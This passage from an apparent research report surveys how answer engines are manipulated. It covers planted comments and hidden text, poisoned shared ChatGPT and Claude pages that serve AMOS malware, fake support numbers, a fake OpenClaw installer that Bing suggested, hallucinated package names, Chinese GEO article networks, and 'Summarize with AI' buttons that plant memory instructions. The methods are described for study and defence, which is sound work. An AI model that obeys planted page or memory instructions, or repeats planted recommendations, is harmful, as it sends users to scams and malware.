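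Some topics were easier to manipulate than others. When agents retrieved the planted text while researching antivirus software, 20–60% of their reports named the invented product, depending on the agent. For cryptocurrency investments, the range was 0–30%. These percentages are rough because each topic had only about 16 questions. The antivirus result is still worrying, since fake antivirus software once made a lot of money.

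A further test used 460 supplement questions adapted from real Reddit posts. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 21.5% of them and recommended a supplement that doesn't exist for 10%. These rates are probably a better guide to what an attacker could expect than those from the main test, because the questions were more varied.

Even so, the test by Zhang and colleagues favored the attacker. They chose the pages to poison from the agents' own search records, and they assumed that moderators would leave the comment up and that the search engine would show it in the snippet. They also counted an attack as successful if the planted name appeared in the report, whereas Chen and colleagues counted links. Someone who reads about an invented antivirus program still has to search for it, or follow the citation to the Reddit thread and find a link there.

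For commercial agents, the researchers could see only which pages the reports cited. User-generated content made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (three of 748) from OpenAI's deep research agent. A planted comment would therefore probably influence Gemini more, although an agent can read a page without citing it.

### Why the results differ so much

The success rates range from 0.2% to 80%, mostly because the experiments treated retrieval differently.

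| Experiment | Chance of retrieval | Success once retrieved | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam that ranked on Google, nine engines | 1.5% of requests | 14.8% cited | 0.2% |
| Planted comment, supplement questions | 21.5% | 46.5% named | 10% |
| Planted comment, main test on Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% named | 31% |
| Hidden text on an invented camera's page | Assumed | 59.4% recommended (34.0% without it) | Not measured |
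| Best of 15 methods, small model | Assumed | 24% moved to first place | Not measured |
| Persuasive text, last of ten Amazon products | Assumed | 80.3% moved to first place | Not measured |

Ordinary spam is limited mainly by retrieval. If a criminal rewrote the SEO-Bench pages so well that the engines cited every page they fetched, the overall success rate would rise only from about 0.2% to 1.5%. To exceed that, the criminal would have to get pages to rank for the engine's rewritten queries or get text onto a page that the engine already retrieves.

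Most of the experiments also promoted invented products, while a fake FanGauge page impersonates a real one. None of the experiments tested what happens when an engine retrieves both the fake page and the developer's site. It might rely on the developer's site, or it might have no good way to choose between two pages presented as official.

Chen and colleagues also didn't test cloaking aimed at AI crawlers. They identified cloaked pages by visiting each page first as Google's crawler and then as an ordinary user. An answer engine's crawler may identify itself differently, in which case the page could treat it as an ordinary user and show it the spam. The pages' poor results are therefore weak evidence of what a criminal could achieve by cloaking for an answer engine's crawler.

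It's also unclear how well the results apply to newer models. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5, which were several generations old by the end of 2026. For a small study, *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, Smirnov (2026) trained a model to rewrite search result snippets. The rewritten snippets got more citations from GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano, but the training failed against GPT-5 mini, which seemed to rely more on a page's web address than on its text.

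If larger models behave the same way, a criminal would gain more from hacking a site with a trusted address than from improving the wording. But a larger or newer model isn't necessarily harder to manipulate. Jin and colleagues easily manipulated models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4, both much more capable than GPT-4o-mini.

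## How are criminals getting their links and downloads into AI answers?

Nobody lost money in those experiments. Evidence about real crimes comes mainly from security companies, which trace infections on their customers' computers to their source. They have described five routes: poisoned pages that appear in both search results and chatbot answers, shared chat pages on AI companies' sites, false customer support numbers, fake installers on code-sharing sites, and names that a model invents and a criminal could register.

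The evidence for these routes is uneven. To show that an AI answer led to a crime, an investigator needs the answer, a person who acted on it, and a loss. Many reports document only the answer. The companies that publish them also sell protection against the attacks they describe, and sometimes claim more in their summaries than their evidence supports.

### Fake utilities for people with good graphics cards

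In May 2026, Microsoft described a campaign that closely resembles the FanGauge example. Its operators imitated six free programs, including HWMonitor, which reads a computer's temperature sensors, and FurMark, which tests graphics cards. Microsoft had found more than 150 of the campaign's domains since March.

Someone who searched for one of these programs could land on a lookalike site and download a file containing the genuine utility. The utility worked, but running it also started a malicious component that quietly installed ScreenConnect, a commercial tool IT departments use to control computers remotely. The attackers then used ScreenConnect to deliver cryptocurrency-mining software.

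Microsoft believes the attackers chose these programs because PC enthusiasts tend to own powerful graphics cards, which can earn much more from mining than an ordinary computer. That explanation fits FurMark and HWMonitor, but it fits less well for PDFgear, a PDF editor that was also among the six, so the targeting may have been looser than Microsoft suggests.

People who install a temperature monitor are likely to notice the heat from cryptomining, so these operators designed their software to check every five seconds and pause mining if the owner was using the computer or the graphics card was busy. It also sent them the card's model and temperature. Microsoft warns that the operators could later use their remote access to steal data or install ransomware, but it doesn't report that they did. It gives no figures for victims or earnings.

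Three things connect the campaign to chatbots:

- In April 2026, Microsoft saw reports that people who had asked chatbots where to download software had received links to the campaign's domains. It says only that these users "may have been directed" there.
- VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and web addresses, held traffic data for the domains that mentioned chatbots as a possible source of visits.
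- Microsoft published one chatbot answer that contained links to the campaign's sites. It calls this example illustrative and says it doesn't indicate a systemic problem with any particular service.

The published answer shows that a chatbot linked to these sites at least once. The traffic data suggest that some people followed such links, although some visitors could have been researchers checking the address, and visitors may not have downloaded anything. Microsoft doesn't trace any infected computer back to a chatbot. Chatbots therefore probably sent the campaign some visitors, but nobody has shown that they caused an infection.

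Nothing in Microsoft's description shows that the operators did anything specifically for chatbots. They built sites to rank in searches for HWMonitor, and an answer engine looking for the same program could have found those sites without any extra work by the operators. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Chatbot Recommendations Abused to Spread Cryptojacking Malware* is less careful, stating as fact that criminals manipulated chatbots' responses and that users became infected as a result.

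This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that about 0.2% of attempts to get ordinary search spam into AI answers succeeded, because that figure is for one page at a time and this campaign had an average of 25 domains for each program it imitated. If an engine independently cited each of 25 sites 0.2% of the time, about 5% of its answers would include at least one of them. The real figure is probably lower, because the sites wouldn't all rank well at once, but a campaign of this size can still appear occasionally with a low success rate per page.

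Fake shops have reached AI answers too. ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) reports that the security company ESET monitored ChatGPT's search results for 30 days and found links to fake stores, cryptocurrency scams, imitation login pages and malicious code. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes tests in which chatbots suggested sites that impersonated either working or closed retailers. A closed shop is convenient to imitate because it has no working site to compete with the copy and perhaps no staff left to complain. Neither set of tests followed customers to see whether they lost money.

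### Chats that criminals publish themselves

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an infected Mac. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the owner had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS" and clicked on a link to chatgpt.com. The analysts had expected to find a phishing email or a fake installer.

The link led to a shared chat page, which is hosted on the AI company's own domain and shows a conversation that a user has chosen to publish. An attacker had set up this one, a real ChatGPT conversation, to end with harmful instructions. The victim saw numbered steps, with assurances that the steps wouldn't touch any personal data. One step was to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac program for typing commands.

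The command installed AMOS, an infostealer for Macs, which first prompted the victim for the computer's password. If it found the companion apps for Ledger or Trezor, two brands of offline cryptocurrency wallet, it replaced them with fakes that requested the owner's recovery phrase. Anyone with that phrase can empty the wallet. The victim saw no security warning because macOS checks downloaded applications but doesn't inspect commands that people paste into Terminal.

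Huntress repeated the search with different wording, such as "free up storage on Mac", and found more poisoned chats, some of them on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Huntress traced the attack from the search to the malware, which is good evidence of a crime, but the evidence doesn't show how much the thieves earned.

Google showed this person the link, and OpenAI's domain made it look trustworthy. The victim was reading a page that a stranger had published, much like a forum post, though they may well have felt that ChatGPT was advising them. A study of malicious links in AI answers would miss this attack because ChatGPT hadn't recommended anything to the victim.

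It's also unclear how the page got to the top of Google. Huntress attributes its position to search poisoning. But The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) reports repeating the search and finding the ChatGPT link at the top of the sponsored results, and Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) also describes the links as ads. Huntress says that both results appeared above the organic ones, which is where Google puts ads. The attackers therefore probably paid for at least some of their visitors, which would make this partly a case of malicious advertising.

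The following May, *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) described a campaign in which search ads played a clearer part. Maharaj works for Push Security, which monitors its customers' browsers for attacks. People at several of its customers had searched for "chatgpt", or a typo such as "cvhatgpt", and clicked on an ad that led to a genuine chatgpt.com address. There they saw a notice that the website was unavailable because of high traffic, with a button to download the desktop app.

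The notice was fake. ChatGPT can write code for a web page and display the page, and the attacker had used this feature to design the notice, then published it. Two small buttons at the top, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", were the only obvious signs that it wasn't from OpenAI. The download button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another domain, which offered malware for Windows and Macs.

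That second site used cloaking. When Push's researchers sent an automated scanner to it, they got a page about a virtual reality company. The Windows version of the malware also checked whether it was running on a real person's computer or in a test environment, according to *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* describes an infostealer as the suspected payload, so it isn't certain how these criminals made their money.

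Attackers have used the same idea with other products. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 29 organisations. People searched Bing for the desktop version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and ended up at a fake download page on Claude's own domain. The page was an "artifact", a small page or app that Claude can build and a user can publish. Artifacts carry a disclaimer that the content is user-generated and unverified, but people evidently still downloaded the file, which gave the attackers remote access to their computers.

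In another case, a sponsored Google result led to a shared Claude chat that posed as an installation guide from Apple Support. The victim followed it and lost passwords, cookies and the keys to their cloud accounts. The newest variant uses a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured and made public. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, reports that attackers named one "Plus 5.6" to make it sound like an official model. The GPT sent users to a fake security check that tricked them into running a harmful Windows command.

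Criminals can use a shared chat page as a doorway page, which gives them many of the advantages of a hacked site without hacking one. An AI company's domain has an excellent reputation, and people expect to see strangers' chats there. Maharaj points out that security tools generally trust these domains, so checking the address won't reveal the attack.

The AI company can delete the page, and Huntress says these campaigns may last only hours or days before that happens. But criminals can easily replace the page, and their other sites may survive. Anthropic had removed the fake Claude page by 22 July, but in August Huntress was still seeing infections through the outside domain that had supplied the malware.

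### A phone number in the answer

Alex Rivlin, an estate agent in Las Vegas, searched Google for Royal Caribbean's 24-hour customer service number to book a shuttle for a cruise. According to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*, the AI Overview gave a scammer's number. Jacobs reports in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* that the call seemed routine, but fraudulent charges appeared on Rivlin's credit card within 24 hours.

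This is one of the clearest accounts of an AI answer leading to a loss. It depends on Rivlin's own Facebook post and video, but he had little reason to invent the part about Google. In a similar case in India, someone looking for help from the grocery service Swiggy Instamart reached a person who asked them to share their screen and accept a request for money. Swiggy Instamart has no support line, so any number an engine found for it would be wrong.

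False support numbers are much older than AI answers. Gizmodo notes that con artists have planted them in Google's results for years. The security company CYJAX found over 154 pages posing as support sites for 14 airlines, all with a phone number and hosted on a free service. These numbers can also reach people through answer engines, and scammers now appear to be writing content for those engines.

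*SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (ZeroFox, July 2025) describes a campaign that put false numbers on government and university websites and on sites where anyone can post, such as Goodreads. The scammers phrased the pages as questions and repeated the same content across many sites. ZeroFox calls such campaigns "not novel" but considers the attempt to influence language models new.

In December 2025, researchers at another security company, Aurascape, asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number. It gave them a scam call centre's number and labelled it the official hotline. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews also gave several fraudulent numbers for Emirates. Aurascape traced the numbers to hacked government and university sites, blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews.

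This fits the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which a short comment on a page an answer engine already fetched was enough to get an invented product into its reports. A scammer who plants a phone number doesn't have to get a new site ranked, and the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The repetition probably helps too, because the same number on a university site, a review site and YouTube looks like agreement between independent sources, even though one person may have posted all of it.

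The largest count comes from three Israeli researchers, whose work appears in Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Their detection system found active campaigns against 374 brands, mostly airlines, travel sites and banks, with thousands of new posts a day. Deleting a post didn't necessarily help, because archived copies could still supply the false number to answer engines. The count seems to be of brands that scammers targeted, and Globes doesn't report how many of them had a false number appear in an AI answer.

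Some of the call centres in this study offered to help with genuine requests, such as cancelling a flight, and then charged far more than the official price. A customer who gets the cancellation they asked for may never realise that the airline charges less. The unlicensed pharmacies had the same advantage.

The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google said that misleading AI-generated information was outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. An error that appears only some of the time can still do harm. If an answer engine gives a false number once in fifty answers, investigators may struggle to reproduce it while many customers still see it.

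A chatbot can also assist a scam by confirming a fake number that the victim found elsewhere. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a number for Facebook support through a Google search, thought it looked suspicious, and asked Meta's own chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot said it was, and he called the scammer. Willison calls the chatbot's answer a "total hallucination", an error that didn't require anyone to poison its sources.

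### An installer that Bing recommended

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. It appeared as Clawdbot in November 2025, became Moltbot in late January 2026, and took its current name three days later. It was already very popular, so many people were looking for a program whose name was only a week or two old.

On 9 February, an alert led Huntress to a computer whose user had searched Bing for "OpenClaw Windows". Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* reports that Bing's AI suggestion linked directly to openclaw-installer, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The user downloaded the installer and ran it.

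The project looked respectable at a glance because most of its visible code came from a genuine project by the internet company Cloudflare, but the installer was unrelated to that code. It contained several infostealers and a program called GhostSocks, which sends the criminals' internet traffic through the victim's connection. This helps them use the accounts they steal. A website may block a login from another country, but a login through GhostSocks seems to come from the victim's home or office. Antivirus software caught many of the files on this computer. The page's instructions for Mac users led to AMOS.

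Of all these cases, this one has the most direct evidence that an answer engine sent someone to malware. Huntress had the infected computer, the user's search and an image of Bing's suggestion. The evidence covers only one user, but Huntress thinks others would very likely have followed the same link if the project had stayed up.

Huntress also concludes that hosting the malware on GitHub was enough to get Bing to recommend it. This is plausible, since Chen and colleagues found that answer engines favour well-known domains. But Huntress didn't test why Bing chose that page, and the project's name may have mattered just as much. OpenClaw was so new that Bing would have had few established pages to choose from, and the name "openclaw-installer" closely matches a search for how to install OpenClaw.

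The criminals may also have tried to look genuine. The account behind the project was created in September 2025 but showed no public activity until late January, when it promoted a different project on OpenClaw's official page. An older account may look less suspicious than a new one.

GitHub removed the projects and accounts within eight hours of Huntress reporting them, but the fake installers had been available since 2 February, about a week before the report. On 11 February, the day after the takedown, somebody created another GitHub project with the same name. A deleted repository (GitHub's term for a project's files), like a seized domain, is easy for criminals to replace. The new one may take longer to become the top suggestion, but Huntress doesn't say whether this one ever did.

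### Names that don't exist yet

In all these cases, the criminal first put something online for people or machines to find. The order is reversed when a model invents a web address and a criminal then registers the domain.

In 2025, the security company Netcraft asked chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for the login pages of 50 brands. According to Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages*, 66% of the domains in the answers belonged to the right brand and 5% to unrelated businesses. The other 29% (28 domains) were unregistered, parked or had no active content.

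Those 28 weren't all available to criminals, because a parked domain already has an owner, who may just be holding it for resale. The percentages count each domain once, however often it came up. A chatbot might give the correct address for a bank nineteen times out of twenty and still add one wrong domain to the total. The test shows that these models sometimes gave addresses that nobody was using, but it doesn't show that a third of people who asked for a login page would get a wrong one.

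Criminals can also exploit AI recommendations of software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from a public registry. Almost anyone can publish a package, so if a model recommends one that doesn't exist, a criminal can publish malware under that name and wait for programmers to install it.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples, then checked the recommended packages against lists of real ones. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

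An invented package name is useful to a criminal only if a model repeats it. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had led to invented packages, ten times each. The model gave the same invented name all ten times in 43% of cases and never repeated it in 39%. Many of these names are therefore predictable enough to exploit, and anyone can find them by asking a model ordinary programming questions. But the study didn't measure whether anyone had exploited them, and its models were several generations old by the end of 2026.

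Researchers have more recently demonstrated an attack on AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as installing software themselves. Cawley (2026), in *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked*, reports that they found nine popular AI platforms vulnerable to the attack, which they call "HalluSquatting". It uses hallucinations to bring computers into a botnet. This is potentially worse than a bad link in an answer, because an agent with permission to install software may do so without a check by a person, who might have hesitated over a strange address.

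Neither Netcraft's test nor Spracklen and colleagues' study identifies a victim, and Cawley describes a vulnerability that researchers found, not a crime they investigated. Netcraft did find that AI search results sometimes led to phishing pages impersonating brands such as Wells Fargo, but the model probably got those addresses from an index rather than inventing them.

Netcraft also predicted that AI search could bring new visitors to older sources of malware, such as blogs offering pirated software. It warned that criminals could fool coding assistants by promoting malicious code through credible-looking GitHub accounts. The fake OpenClaw installer came close to this a few months later, although it fooled a search engine's AI instead of a coding assistant. Registering invented names is still mostly a prediction.

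### Mostly the old business with a new entrance

Some of these routes have stronger evidence than others, and in one of them the AI system doesn't recommend anything:

| Route | Best evidence | Did an AI system recommend the harmful page or number? | What is new about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned download sites | Real infections, none traced to a chatbot | Yes, at least once | Chatbots can repeat links built for search |
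| Shared chat pages | Infections traced back to a search | No, search results and ads did | The AI company hosts the bait |
| False support numbers | Victims' own accounts and researchers' test questions | Yes | Scammers write for answer engines |
| Fake installers on GitHub | One infection traced to an AI suggestion | Yes | The AI suggestion replaces a search result |
| Invented names | Tests and demonstrations | Yes, in tests | The model chooses the name |

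The rest of the value chain has changed much less. AMOS is malware that its makers rent to other criminals, and Sophos notes public reports of it from at least April 2023. It accounted for almost 40% of the company's Mac protection updates in 2025. The people behind the poisoned chats therefore didn't need to write an infostealer, just as fake antivirus affiliates didn't need to write the programs they sold. The ransomware group BlackBasta had used GhostSocks before it appeared in the fake OpenClaw installer. Scam call centres were taking calls from search users long before AI Overviews existed.

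Criminals can therefore target AI answers with little extra work. The operators of the fake HWMonitor sites already needed their domains, download and mining software for ordinary search, so any visitors from a chatbot were additional. Scammers can likewise use the same false support number to get calls from both Google's ordinary results and AI answers.

It also means that the number of attacks is weak evidence of how much criminals earn from AI answers. A criminal who is already poisoning search results can leave the same pages up even if a chatbot almost never mentions them, whereas one who had to build a separate business to target AI answers would presumably stop if it lost money.

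## Is there a market that sells places in AI answers?

Criminals who want to get into AI answers may be able to hire specialists to do it. Fake antivirus sellers bought access to infected computers from specialists, and in China specialists now openly sell GEO. The GEO sellers' customers seem to be mostly ordinary businesses, and there is little direct evidence that criminals are among them.

The trade got national attention on 15 March 2026, when the state broadcaster CCTV covered it in its annual consumer-rights show. At CCTV's request, someone in the industry had made up a smartwatch called the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". According to China Media Project (2026), this person used a program bought on an ordinary shopping site to write reviews by imaginary customers and experts, then spread them online. Within hours a popular chatbot recommended the watch,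 and three days later several chatbots were recommending it.

The Apollo-9 had no genuine reviews to contradict the fake ones, so the demonstration shows that the method can work but not how often it does. The method is simple and requires no hidden instructions to the model. CGTN (2026), a channel of the same state media group, explains that software writes large numbers of articles and many accounts post them. An answer engine then finds the same claim in several places and treats it as confirmed.

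China Media Project reports that a three-month subscription costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765). One company told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could guarantee a place in the top three on any AI platform. Some vendors also offer to plant false information about a client's competitors.

Before the broadcast, 陈, 杨 and 王 had reported in *《环球时报》记者调查采访GEO服务公司* that companies were selling these services openly. They quote a law professor who searched for skincare products and got an AI summary listing five cleansing oils, four from major brands and one from a company the professor had never heard of.

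### Following two paid articles

This trade is hard to study from the outside because a paid article looks much like any other. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, therefore began by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noting which accounts published them. One account was on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, and the other was on 360kuai, a content platform run by the search company Qihoo 360.

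An article that promotes a client has to name it, so the researchers collected client names from the titles of those accounts' other articles. They dropped names that also appear often in ordinary writing and searched for the rest. The searches found more accounts, whose article titles supplied more names. The researchers also searched Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu.

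They accepted an account into the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and met at least one of these conditions:

- It promoted two or more clients.
- It used the same title as another account for the same client, or a very similar one.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The search ended with 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets. The remaining 1,985 accounts had published 466,357 articles that the researchers classed as paid placements.

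That total is an estimate, because the researchers know of payment only for the two articles they ordered themselves. Only 11% of the placements had a known client's name in the title. Software classified the rest by their format, their wording or the history of the account. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels.

The test of the accounts gives little evidence that the rule can keep ordinary accounts out. A person judged 72 accounts without seeing which conditions they met. The rule had accepted 65 of them, and 60 of those did belong in the network, a precision of 92%. But only seven of the 72 were ordinary accounts, and the rule wrongly accepted five of those seven. Accepting all 72 would have given a precision of 90%.

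Tang and colleagues estimate that the search also missed about a third of the Bilibili accounts that could be found by searching for client names.

The network has been described as one operation, but it may be several. An agency's account would qualify for the list simply by promoting two clients, so the list could include accounts run by rival agencies. The clients also include GEO vendors, with 2,628 placements advertising their services. The 3,755 accounts may therefore make up a large part of a market rather than belong to one company.

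### Articles with almost no readers

The median network account on Bilibili has nine followers. Many accounts have names that suggest a news outlet or an expert, and they mix reposted news with their placements so that the page looks like an industry bulletin. But 68% of the Bilibili accounts that the researchers followed most closely had published a placement as their very first article. (These "core" accounts exclude a group that mostly posts car makers' press releases.)

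An account like this would be nearly worthless for advertising to people, but it can still be useful if a search engine or answer engine finds its articles. The typical article has changed to suit these engines. The share of core Bilibili placements that ranked or recommended products rose from 16% to 57% between 2024 and 2025, while Chinese chatbots were adding web search. The title is a question such as "Which brand of liver tablets is best?", and the article ranks the client first.

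The accounts are clearly coordinated, whoever owns them. For the median little-known client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account promoted it, another account did too. The expected share would be 29.4% if the accounts had chosen their weeks independently. Some accounts were included in the network only because of same-day posting, which could have produced this result by itself, but the pattern remained when the researchers repeated the test without those accounts.

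The researchers also found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles, with the copy usually appearing about half an hour after the original. One Baijiahao account had published 17 articles, and 16 of them matched titles on the Bilibili account that had carried the researchers' own order, with a median gap of 30 seconds.

In one campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming the client, a bicycle company, between June 2024 and September 2026. Many described a supposedly traditional hierarchy of road-bike makers, "one king and four queens", in which the client was king. When the researchers asked for a ranking of road bikes, Baidu's answer engine, Wenxin, repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

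### How much of this do answer engines cite?

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put ten shopping questions to nine answer engines, usually three times each. The engines included Wenxin, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini and both of Google's AI search products. In one question, the researchers asked for a GEO vendor. For the other nine questions, they checked the pages the engines cited against their own records of the network.

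They couldn't see who had paid for a page, so they counted matches in three ways:

| Level | A cited page counts if | All nine engines | Wenxin | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A network account published it | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Extended | It meets the strict test, its title closely matches a network article for the same client, or its byline names a network account | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
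| Broad | It meets the extended test, or it names the client anywhere | 20% | 38% | 16% |

The strict count misses articles copied to other websites. The broad count includes them, but it also includes honest magazine reviews that mention the client. The network's real share of the cited pages is probably between the two, though even a strict match doesn't prove that anyone paid for that page.

The researchers based their questions on the placements' titles, so these percentages apply only to questions the network was already trying to answer. The network's share of everything answer engines cite must be far smaller.

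Wenxin accounts for roughly five out of six strict matches, calculated from the figures for each engine. Among the pages cited by the other eight engines, about 1% were strict matches and 3% extended ones. Wenxin takes many of its sources from Baijiahao, which the same company owns. Of the accounts that had promoted the clients in these questions, the engines cited 13 out of 62 on Baijiahao and 4 out of 391 on Bilibili. The choice of platform therefore seems to matter much more than the number of accounts.

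ChatGPT's zeros are weak evidence that it resists these campaigns today, because the researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through a programming interface, and both models were already old by then.

### Did the placements get clients into the answers?

A client presumably cares more about being recommended than about having its articles cited. In a second test, the researchers chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight engines one question about each client's type of product. The answers named the client 52% of the time and the category's leading brand 68% of the time.

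That result doesn't show that paying helped the clients. A company that can afford months of placements may also have plenty of customers and genuine reviews. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page did, and 15% of the time when none did. A popular brand would appear in both the pages and the answers even without paid articles, which would produce the same pattern.

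It would be more useful to compare clients with similar small brands that hadn't bought placements, since comparing them with category leaders doesn't solve this problem. Better still, researchers could invent twenty brands, buy articles for ten of them at random, and see which ones the engines recommended. Tang and colleagues had already paid for articles about one fictitious company, but none of their questions was about it.

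There is some evidence against a strong effect from placements. Clients that published more of them weren't named more often, either in this test or in a separate one with 40 other clients. How often the engines named a client varied mainly by product category, from at least 79% of answers in five categories to 17% or fewer in four. Clients who are hard to promote may buy more articles, which would hide a real benefit. But anyone paying for a guaranteed top-three place is probably getting less than the vendor promised.

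Zhang and colleagues' experiments with planted comments make it plausible that paid articles can still influence an answer, but there is no measurement of how much difference a real campaign makes.

### What changed after the broadcast?

The CCTV show gave the agencies a reason to be more careful. Official pressure followed on 30 April 2026, when China's internet regulator began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its announcement, translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists malicious GEO marketing as a form of "AI data poisoning". The campaign also targeted people who sold tools or lessons for it.

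In December 2025, half of the network's core Bilibili placements had a ranking in the title, such as a top ten. By September 2026, only 18% did. The share with a buyer's question in the title instead of a ranking rose from 14% to 22%.

Some of that fall may have happened before the broadcast, since December was three months earlier. Comparing the same accounts before and after the broadcast is more informative. Among 135 accounts that published at least 20 placements in each period, the overall share of rankings fell from 54% to 40%. The median account changed little, so most of the fall came from large changes in some accounts.

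Meanwhile, the number of core Bilibili accounts publishing placements each month didn't fall. Rewriting a title takes almost no effort, and these agencies seem to have found it easier to change their format than to stop.

But this count could also miss successful enforcement. The researchers collected their data in October 2026 and could see only accounts that still existed. If Bilibili had deleted an account in May, that account would be missing from the March figures as well as the June ones, so its removal wouldn't appear as a decline.

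Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a bulletin on the first phase of the campaign, reports that the regulator acted against more than 26,000 accounts and that 1,300 AI products were taken off sale. It lists data poisoning among the campaign's targets but gives no separate figure for GEO, so thousands of those accounts could have published placements, or hardly any.

The bicycle company's campaign changed later than most. From March to August 2026, 87 of its 118 placements were still rankings. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 placements took other forms. Many of these warned readers about misleading rankings and AI answers, then explained where the company "really" stood.

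Tang and colleagues note that this coincided with the regulator's 2 September bulletin on the second phase, though they say their data can't link the two. They say the bulletin names malicious GEO marketing, but the text in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) doesn't mention GEO. It covers fake disaster footage, impersonation and content that harms children, among other things, and the closest it gets to GEO is a case about software that runs fake accounts. The bulletin is therefore a poor explanation for the switch.

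The regulator may have pressured the agency privately, or the client may have asked for something different. In April, China's market regulator had announced a separate six-month campaign on internet advertising, according to GMT8 Press' *The State Administration for Market Regulation* (2026). The broadcast and the two campaigns overlap too much to separate their effects.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

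Some companies have tried to influence AI recommendations without publishing any articles. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request is to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

Many assistants now have a memory feature that saves facts about the user for later conversations. If the assistant follows the request, it may favour that company weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button. Some requests included a whole paragraph of advertising for the assistant to save.

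Microsoft found 50 of these requests, from 31 companies, by examining links in email traffic over 60 days. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. A free software package called CiteMET provides the code for the button, so a company doesn't have to hire an agency.

Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, or whether any assistant's recommendations changed afterwards. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases behaviour reported earlier no longer worked. The finding is therefore good evidence of what companies attempted, but not of whether they succeeded.

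A planted memory affects only the person who clicked, but removing the page from a search index won't erase that memory. A criminal could copy the button for free, but it would usually be a roundabout way to spread a fake download, because anyone who can click the button is already on the criminal's page and could be offered the file there. It might suit an investment scam better, since the victim may take weeks to decide and ask an assistant for advice meanwhile. One of the requests Microsoft found was for assistants to remember a financial blog as the best source on cryptocurrency, though Microsoft had no evidence that the blog was a scam.

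### Do criminals buy places too?

Most of what Tang and colleagues found isn't search poisoning in the sense of leading people to a criminal's site. Someone who believes the article about the bicycle company can still buy a real bicycle. But Chinese law requires advertising to be recognisable as such, so an unlabelled article promoting a client can break the rules even if everything in it is true.

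The line is less clear when a placement makes false claims about health or money. One engine cited a page that ranked a brand of quercetin, a dietary supplement, first for a "lung-clearing effect" that it claimed was 87% ahead. Someone with a lung disease who relied on that claim could be badly hurt, even if the company delivers what they ordered.

Tang and colleagues report that 96% of the placements for little-known clients promoted ordinary commerce. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, pornography and other illicit trades. However, the 96% describes what the clients sell, not how honest they are. It appears to be the total for six industries, including health products at 17% and financial services at 14%. The financial clients include sellers of cryptocurrency services and loans, businesses in which fraud is common. The researchers do not say whether any client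 was acting legally.

At least one client, a company selling stock-market advice, had already been penalized by a regulator. When the researchers asked whether the company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned a regulatory penalty. The network had published articles defending the company, and five of the answers cited at least one of them. The paid articles evidently didn't hide the company's record, but a new scam would have no such record for the engines to find.

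Before calculating the 96%, the researchers also excluded a more obvious kind of crime. They treated 335 accounts, whose titles mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines, as a different operation. That was reasonable for a study of paid promotion, but it means the network looks clean partly because of how they defined it. They sorted the accounts by title, which can't show whether the hotline scammers ran their own accounts or paid an agency.

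Still, 335 accounts is a lot compared with the 3,755 in the network. Scammers were publishing on the same platforms as the agencies, under titles that contained some of the same company names. The study doesn't report whether any answer engine repeated one of the scammers' phone numbers, but Aurascape's tests with airline hotlines suggest that this could happen.

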